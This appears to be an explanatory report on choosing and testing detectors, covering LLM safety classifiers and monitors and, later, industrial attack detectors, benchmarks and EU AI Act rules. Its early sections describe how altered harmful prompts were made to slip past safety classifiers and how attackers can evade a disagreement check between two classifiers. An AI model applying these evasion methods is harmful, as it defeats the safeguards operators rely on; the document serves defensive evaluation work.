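There is less evidence on other languages. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, June 2026, since substantially revised) tested a monitor that detects shifts without labelled data. It compares the distribution of a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with that of earlier scores and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. One test switched from harmless prompts to harmful ones in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore. On average, the monitor detected the switch after 32 inputs for a classifier based on the small language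 model DeBERTa and after 94 for Llama Guard 3. Because both the language and the harmfulness of the prompts changed, the test does not show how much accuracy either classifier lost on Singlish.

Leong's monitor also raised more false alarms when the traffic included creative writing, code and longer conversations, with the rate rising from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the monitor on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The DeBERTa classifier itself flagged 62% of the creative-writing prompts, which were supposed to be harmless. An operator whose users write fiction would need to know this before choosing the classifier, but a benchmark without fiction would not show it.

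### What each check costs

Checking every request with a second large model can nearly double computing costs. Anthropic has published figures for two generations of its constitutional classifiers, which it trains on artificial examples based on written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) reports that the first generation added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

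The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with its question. This used about 50% more compute than the earlier system. Testers found two serious weaknesses in it in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. The new rate is less than half the old one, but the counts are small. If the systems were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the new one about a quarter of the time.

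To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front. It reads everything and passes about 10% of exchanges to the expensive one. If the cheap classifier costs a third as much, the cost per exchange is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43

times that of the expensive classifier alone. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, so it is the obvious place to look for further savings. The final system therefore uses a probe as its first stage.

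Anthropic reports that this system costs over 40 times less than the exchange classifier. It costs about 27 times less than the previous generation, which was cheaper than the exchange classifier. If the previous generation still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the new system would add roughly 1%. In a trial, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. That figure includes any correct alarms, so the system wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of exchanges.

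Google DeepMind reached a similar design, in which a probe classifies the clear cases and a language model handles the uncertain ones. One combination with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although Kramár and colleagues warn that this result has wide uncertainty. All of these savings were reported by the developers themselves.

Leong gives a small independent example of what a second check costs. Checking 1,000 requests cost $0.017 with the language model gpt-4o-mini and another $0.223 with gpt-4.1. The typical wait was 0.7 seconds for the first model and 1.2 seconds for the second.

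Limiting a classifier's output to save money can also disable it without anyone noticing, because models that reason before answering spend part of the limit on reasoning. With a limit of 16 tokens, Leong got no valid score from o3, o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro in 100 attempts each. The software recorded the empty replies as a score of 1, so the models appeared to rate everything as dangerous. A default of 0 would have let everything through. For half of o3's replies to be valid, the limit had to be 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts and 117 on altered harmful ones. A limit that looks adequate on ordinary traffic may therefore be too low for attacks.

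### Watching for disagreement

An attack designed to fool one classifier may not fool another. Leong tested whether a large difference between two classifiers' scores could reveal such attacks. The first was the DeBERTa-based classifier. An automatic search altered 100 harmful prompts, and 49 of them then scored low enough to pass.

Llama Guard 3, as the second classifier, exposed 37 of the 49 prompts (75.5%). Text-Moderation, a smaller classifier with the same architecture as the first, exposed 46 (93.9%), and the two together exposed 48. Random changes of the same length raised an alarm on only 6 of 49 prompts, so the method responds to more than strange-looking text. The second classifier also doesn't seem to need a different architecture from the first, although four models are too few to settle this.

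The alarm threshold was the difference that 5% of unaltered inputs exceed. If harmless traffic behaves the same way, this threshold would cause 500 false alarms per 10,000 requests, a hundred times as many as the exchanges Anthropic's system flagged. With gpt-4o-mini as the second classifier and a simpler rule, the detection rate was 83.7% and the false-alarm rate was 0.7% on 1,000 harmless prompts. This is more practical but still means 70 false alarms per 10,000 requests.

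Disagreement between the classifiers is informative only when one is right and the other is wrong. In a separate trial with 50 harmful prompts, both classifiers generally gave high scores, and the disagreement check flagged only one prompt. This does little harm, because the first classifier already raises an alarm on prompts it recognises. A harmful prompt that both classifiers accept is dangerous because neither the first classifier nor the disagreement check flags it.

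Leong also simulated attackers who had full access to two versions of the same classifier. When the attackers tried to fool both versions, 11 of 20 prompts passed both, though some of those had passed one version from the start. Of the 13 prompts that both versions had originally flagged, 6 passed both after the attack.

Another simulated attacker tried to get harmful prompts past the first classifier while keeping the two classifiers' scores close together. These aims conflict if the second classifier still gives the prompt a high score for harm, and the attack can then stall before the first score falls below the threshold. In the typical stalled attempt, the scores were 0.25 apart, which matches Leong's calculation. The first classifier still flagged 14 of 20 prompts in this test, but only 3 of 10 when Leong repeated it with another pair of classifiers. Whether the attack stalls also depends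 on how the attacker balances the two aims, so a defender cannot rely on it.

A second model can estimate whether a guard model's verdict is right. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested this in October on 13 data sets held out of training. Accuracy rose by only 6.8 percentage points for one strong guard model, but the second model's AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones was high for both strong and weak guard models. An operator could use the second model's estimates to send the most doubtful verdicts to a person, even where that model is not accurate enough to overrule the guard model.

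## Choosing a detector for a safety-critical setting

A detector that does well on one measure often does badly on another, so a buyer has to decide which measures matter at a particular site. The following procedure makes that decision in five steps:

1. Name the harm and work out how long an attack or fault takes to cause it.
2. List the inputs that an attacker can change.
3. Set hard limits on false alarms, undetected impact and detection delay.
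4. Discard every detector that breaks a limit.
5. Compare the remaining detectors by expected cost and by worst case.

Buyers should set the limits before they see any test results. Otherwise it is tempting to adjust the limits until a favourite product passes.

### The time available for an alarm

Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack or fault to the alarm. How much delay is acceptable depends on the site:

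time available = time to harm − time needed to respond.

If an attack on a plant's cooling system bursts a tank after ten minutes, and a safe shutdown takes four minutes, the alarm must come within six minutes of the attack's start. If an operator spends two minutes checking each alarm before starting the shutdown, the alarm must come within four.

In this hypothetical plant, two detectors each eventually catch 96% of attacks and raise one false alarm a day, but they differ in how quickly they respond.

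| Share of attacks | Slower detector | Faster detector |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm within six minutes | 80% | 94% |
| Alarm too late | 16% | 2% |
| No alarm | 4% | 4% |
| Tank bursts | 20% | 6% |

The slower detector lets more than three times as many attacks burst the tank, although both detectors have the same detection rate and the same time between false alarms.

The share of alarms that come in time is a better measure than the average delay. If one detector always takes five minutes and another takes one minute in 80% of attacks and 15 minutes in the rest, the second has the shorter average delay (3.8 minutes). But at this plant it is late in a fifth of attacks, while the first is never late. Averages also usually leave out attacks that raise no alarm, so missing the difficult attacks can lower a detector's average delay.

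The delay also depends on the strength of the attack. Under the CUSUM rule from the water plant, a constant residual r raises an alarm after about

threshold / (r − δ)

steps, where δ is the allowance for noise. With the earlier settings, a threshold of 0.05 m and δ = 0.002 m, the tank overflows once the false readings add up to 0.3 m.

| Error per step | Alarm | Errors add up to 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|
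| 0.008 m | step 9 | step 38 |
| 0.004 m | step 26 | step 75 |
| 0.002 m | never | step 150 |

A weaker attack takes longer to detect but also longer to do damage, so testers need to compare the two times for each strength of attack. Doubling the threshold would reduce false alarms but roughly double the detection delay. If a vendor quotes the delay at one threshold and the false-alarm rate at another, no single setting of the detector will achieve both figures.

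### What the attacker can change

The list of inputs determines which tests are relevant. At the plant, an attacker might be able to falsify temperature readings sent over the network but not readings from a pressure gauge wired directly to the control room. A test that changes both would underrate a detector that relies on the gauge. If a test changes only one temperature sensor at a time, it would overrate a detector that misses coordinated changes. The visibility margin can help find this weakness.

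When it is unclear whether an attacker can change an input, it is safer to assume that they can. But a test that assumes the attacker controls every sensor and actuator can't help the buyer choose between products, because no detector can protect a plant from such an attacker.

Some hazards, such as storms and worn-out sensors, involve no attacker. They do not adapt to the detector, so recorded examples are a reasonable basis for testing it.

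### Setting the limits

Each limit should follow from a fact about the site. The limit on false alarms depends on how many alarms staff can investigate. The limit on undetected impact depends on the physical margin, such as the space left in a tank, and the limit on delay depends on the time available. If the plant shuts down automatically whenever the detector reports high confidence, calibration error needs a limit too.

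Suppose the plant's managers decide that at most 10% of attacks may burst the tank. The faster detector seems to meet this limit, since 6% of test attacks burst the tank, but how strong this evidence is depends on the number of attacks in the test. If the true rate were exactly 10%, a test with 100 attacks would show six or fewer burst tanks about 12% of the time. A test with 200 attacks would show 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time, so the buyer should ask for the larger test. Even then, the calculation applies only to attacks like those in the test, not to an attacker who searches for a weakness.

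Hard limits can treat nearly identical detectors very differently. Under a 10% limit, a detector that fails in 9.9% of attacks passes and one that fails in 10.1% does not. This is a fair objection to a limit chosen because it is a round number. It is less persuasive when the limit marks a physical event, such as the last moment for a shutdown, because an alarm a few seconds later comes too late to save the tank.

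### What a single score can hide

Many buyers prefer to combine all the measures into one weighted score. The weights determine how much a gain on one measure offsets a loss on another. If the detection rates for two types of attack have equal weight, a ten-point gain on one offsets a ten-point loss on the other, even if the loss reduces that rate to zero.

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) compares eight detectors of altered images against several kinds of attack. The figures below are for handwritten digits and 19 attacks in which the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector.

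| Detector | Average detection rate | Lowest detection rate | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 77.2% | 0.01% | 0% |
| LID | 76.1% | 57.4% | 1.2% |
| Feature squeezing | 94.6% | 67.0% | 5.3% |
| NIC | 99.8% | 98.8% | 10.1% |

NSS checks an image for unnatural statistics, and LID examines the image's nearest neighbours. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's predictions on an image and on simplified copies of it. NIC checks whether activity inside the classifier follows its usual pattern from layer to layer.

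NSS has a higher average detection rate than LID and no false alarms, so any score that combines only these two averages would rank it higher. But NSS misses almost every image from JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels, and an attacker who finds this out can use JSMA every time.

The average also depends on which attacks the testers include. Fourteen of the 19 attacks are variants of three closely related methods (FGSM, BIM and PGD), and NSS was trained on PGD images. If the six attack families were weighted equally, NSS would average about 68% and LID about 80%.

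The choice is clearer when a site sets hard limits. If the false-alarm rate must stay below 2% and the detector must catch at least 50% of each type of attack, LID is the only one of the four that qualifies. If a 6% false-alarm rate is acceptable, feature squeezing also qualifies and catches more attacks than LID. If the site can tolerate 11%, NIC is the best choice for handwritten digits. It might not be for other images, because its lowest detection rate on small colour photographs was 43.6%, below the 50% minimum.

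LID's results were steady, but Aldahdooh and colleagues trained a separate version of it for each attack and tested each version on the same attack. A defender rarely knows which attack to prepare for, so LID's lowest rate in practice could be well below 57%.

Averaging is right when nobody chooses the inputs to cause harm, the frequencies are known, and the losses are small enough to even out over time. If fog affects a camera on 30 days a year and rain on 100, a monitor's average performance should weight fog and rain by those frequencies. False alarms can also be averaged, as long as no single one is dangerous. For deliberate attacks, an average is useful only for comparing detectors that already meet the limits, and the buyer should still check performance on the worst type of attack.

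### Expected cost and worst case

At the invented plant, a limit of 10% excludes the slower detector, however cheap it is to run. This would be appropriate if a burst tank could injure someone. If the site is unstaffed and the damage is purely financial, the managers might accept 25%. Both detectors then pass, and cost can decide between them:

yearly cost = attacks per year × share that cause harm × cost of the harm + false shutdowns per year × cost of a shutdown.

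Suppose a burst tank costs €5 million and the managers expect one attack every two years. Staff recognise most false alarms at once, but the faster detector's false alarms look more like real attacks, so it causes 12 false shutdowns a year, compared with two for the slower detector. The production lost during these shutdowns is an availability cost.

| Yearly cost | Slower detector | Faster detector |
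|---|---|---|
| Burst tanks | €500,000 | €150,000 |
| False shutdowns at €20,000 each | €40,000 | €240,000 |
| Total | €540,000 | €390,000 |
| False shutdowns at €50,000 each | €100,000 | €600,000 |
| Total | €600,000 | €750,000 |

The faster detector is cheaper if a false shutdown costs less than €35,000, and the slower one is cheaper above that.

The frequency of attacks is the least certain number here. Instead of trying to estimate it exactly, the managers can calculate how frequent attacks must be to justify the faster detector's extra shutdowns. If a false shutdown costs €50,000, attacks must come more often than about once every 17 months. Judging whether they do is easier than estimating their exact frequency.

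The worst case can point to a different detector. Suppose the test contained 90 sudden attacks and 10 gradual ones:

| Alarm in time | Slower detector | Faster detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden attacks | 72 of 90 | 89 of 90 |
| Gradual attacks | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| All attacks | 80% | 94% |

An attacker who knows which detector the plant uses would choose gradual attacks against the faster one and burst the tank half the time. Either type of attack would succeed 20% of the time against the slower one. The faster detector is better if attackers keep using the same mix of attacks, but the slower one may be better if they adapt. Ten gradual attacks are too few to be sure, so the managers should test more of them before buying.

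### Estimating the risk of adversarial damage

The plant's managers could list the types of attack by hand. Attacks on image models vary continuously in size, and a buyer who tests at only one size may get a misleading ranking. Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, propose a measure that covers all sizes. They define the probability of damage as

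P(damage) = P(attack succeeds) × P(nobody detects it, given that it succeeds),

and multiply it by the cost of the damage to get the risk.

To estimate the probability, testers run several attacks on each image and keep the smallest change that fools the model. They look up how likely a change of that size is to go undetected, and average this over all images. An image on which no attack succeeds counts as 0%. Suppose the smallest successful changes to three images would go undetected with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, and no attack succeeds on a fourth. The estimate is (90% + 50% + 10% + 0%) / 4, or 37.5%.

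Klemenc and Trittenbach compared four classifiers, three of them trained for robustness, on 200 small colour photographs. The last two columns show how many images the attacks could use to fool each classifier with changes of up to 2/255 or 8/255.

| Classifier | Estimated probability of damage | Fooled at 2/255 | Fooled at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.76 | 70% | 100% |
| Engstrom-Robust | 0.44 | 16% | 48% |
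| Rice-Overfit | 0.43 | 20% | 42% |
| Carmon-Semi | 0.33 | 13% | 33% |

Engstrom-Robust looks safer than Rice-Overfit at the smaller size and less safe at the larger one, so a buyer who fixed a single size in advance would rank them by an arbitrary choice. The new measure avoids this choice, but the two differ by only 0.01 on it, which is too small to mean much with 200 images. Carmon-Semi is best in all three columns, so the buyer would pick it whichever column they used.

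The estimates also give only a relative ranking, not real probabilities of damage. Klemenc and Trittenbach had no detector or human inspector to test, so they assumed that a change is as easy to detect as it is likely to fool the four classifiers on average. Adding a fifth classifier would therefore change every estimate. A buyer with a real detector could measure how often it misses changes of each size and use those figures instead.

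The method assumes an attacker who cannot consult the detector and only keeps changes small. An adaptive attacker would do better, so the estimates are too low for that case. The method also assumes that every successful attack does the same amount of harm. Multiplying the probability that an attack succeeds by the probability that it goes undetected is still useful for the plant, provided that "undetected" is changed to "not detected in time".

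### Benchmarks for a particular use

Most buyers cannot run all these tests and will start from published benchmarks. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Rothlauf and colleagues, 2025) mainly criticizes these benchmarks for pooling data from unrelated uses. To illustrate the problem, the paper introduces a deliberately simple detector called Quantiles. Its suspicion score is the share of an input's features below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data.

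Quantiles had the second-best average rank by AUROC when compared with four established or recent detectors on ADBench, a widely used collection of data sets, but the differences between it and the others were not statistically significant. Yet Quantiles cannot detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because each of the anomaly's features has an ordinary value. The result is weak evidence that Quantiles is good, but it suggests that average rank across data sets is a poor way to tell detectors apart.

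Röchner and colleagues propose organising benchmarks by scenario. A scenario describes the type of anomaly, the type of data, the time available for processing and the objective. They give three examples:

| Use | Processing | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Real time | Severity of the event |
| Quality control of medical records | Batches | Finding errors with different causes |
| Financial fraud | Near real time | Risk scores and robustness to new scams |

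A detector that takes an hour to return a result could be excellent for medical records but useless in a car. Between ten and a few dozen scenarios are expected to cover most uses.

Röchner and colleagues also discuss objections to their proposal. Large pooled benchmarks give researchers a common reference point and show whether a method works in more than one field. With many objectives to choose from, developers could also pick whichever one makes their product look best. Röchner and colleagues reply that the scenario should determine the objective before anyone tests a detector. This is a good answer if the research community agrees on the scenarios, but it has not done so yet. They also report no experiment showing that buyers would choose better under their proposal. Even with a scenario benchmark, buyers would need to apply their own limits, since one plant may have six minutes to respond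 and another in the same scenario only six seconds.

Developers can also tune a detector to a public benchmark. Röchner and colleagues recommend keeping the anomalies private, as the organisers of one physics challenge did. A buyer can do the same by withholding some test attacks from the vendors.

### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* sets no numerical limits. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which can be achieved through measures such as backup and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against inputs designed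 to make a model fail.

The article does not mention detection delay or undetected impact. A provider could declare 99% accuracy without telling the buyer whether the alarm comes in time, so the buyer has to ask. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually define "appropriate" more precisely.

These requirements do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as machinery. The National Law Review notes that Annex III includes critical infrastructure and that the requirements for Annex III uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed that date.

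A detector's intended purpose can affect whether it counts as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems that only improve performance or convenience do not qualify. The same detection software would therefore appear to have a safety function if it were sold to prevent burst tanks, but not if it were sold to save energy. Buyers therefore have reason to check the stated purpose as well as the test results.

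ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing whether biometric systems recognise spoofs such as masks and printed photographs, is closer to the procedure described here because testers report results separately for each type of attack. Separate results show when a face scanner stops every photograph but no masks, which an average across all attacks could obscure.

### Retesting after updates

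A change to the plant can make an unchanged detector unsuitable. If a stronger pump makes the tank burst after eight minutes instead of ten, the alarm must come within four minutes instead of six. The old test recordings are still useful if they include the time of each alarm, because the managers can recount how many alarms came within the new limit.

A detector should be tested again whenever it changes, because retraining can produce a model with the same accuracy but different behaviour, as the experiments with random seeds showed. A plant that retrains its detector every month should test several training runs before buying and require all of them to pass. After each update, it should repeat the old attacks and search for new ones designed for the updated version. The plant can keep the old version running until the new one passes.

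Klemenc and Trittenbach offer a way to reduce this work. If people's ability to notice a change depends only on its size, testers can measure that ability once for each use and repeat only the attacks for each new model. The assumption is reasonable for similar models on similar images, but a new kind of attack may be harder to notice at the same size, in which case testers have to measure people's ability again.

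Managers should also retest when the attacker's access changes, for example when a contractor connects a previously isolated sensor to the network.

### When no detector passes

If the 10% limit at the invented plant applies to each type of attack separately, both detectors fail. The slower one lets 20% of each type burst the tank, and the faster one lets 50% of gradual attacks do so. The managers should not relax the limit just because no product meets it, since they have several better options.

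The managers could run both detectors and respond to an alarm from either. At least 89 of the 90 sudden attacks and 8 of the 10 gradual ones would then raise an alarm in time. If the detectors miss different gradual attacks, all 10 could raise an alarm in time. There could be up to two false alarms a day, and the managers would have to check that staff can handle them.

They could also change the plant. Faster valves that cut the shutdown from four minutes to two would give every detector eight minutes to raise the alarm instead of six. If half of the slower detector's late alarms came in those two extra minutes, the share of attacks that burst the tank would fall from 20% to 12%. If they added a mechanical relief valve that fails once in 100 times and that an attacker cannot reach, the slower detector's 20% would fall to 0.2%. Removing remote access to the temperature sensors could prevent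 some of the attacks altogether.

Sometimes no available model comes close to the limit. Researchers tested two image classifiers with a wide range of defences against many kinds of attack, and every configuration exceeded the failure rates allowed for safety-critical systems by several orders of magnitude. Where lives are at stake, they used a limit of one failure per billion seconds, or about 32 years. The exact gap is hard to interpret because they divided errors by computing time, so the same model would have a higher failure rate on a faster computer. But the gap is too large for this to change the conclusion. A model that checks ten images a second and is wrong on one in 10,000 makes an error about every 17 minutes, even without an attacker.

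A buyer in this position can still use the model for tasks where an error does no serious harm, such as helping an operator decide which camera to look at first. Something else then has to provide the safety function, such as a relief valve, a lower operating speed or a person with enough time to act.
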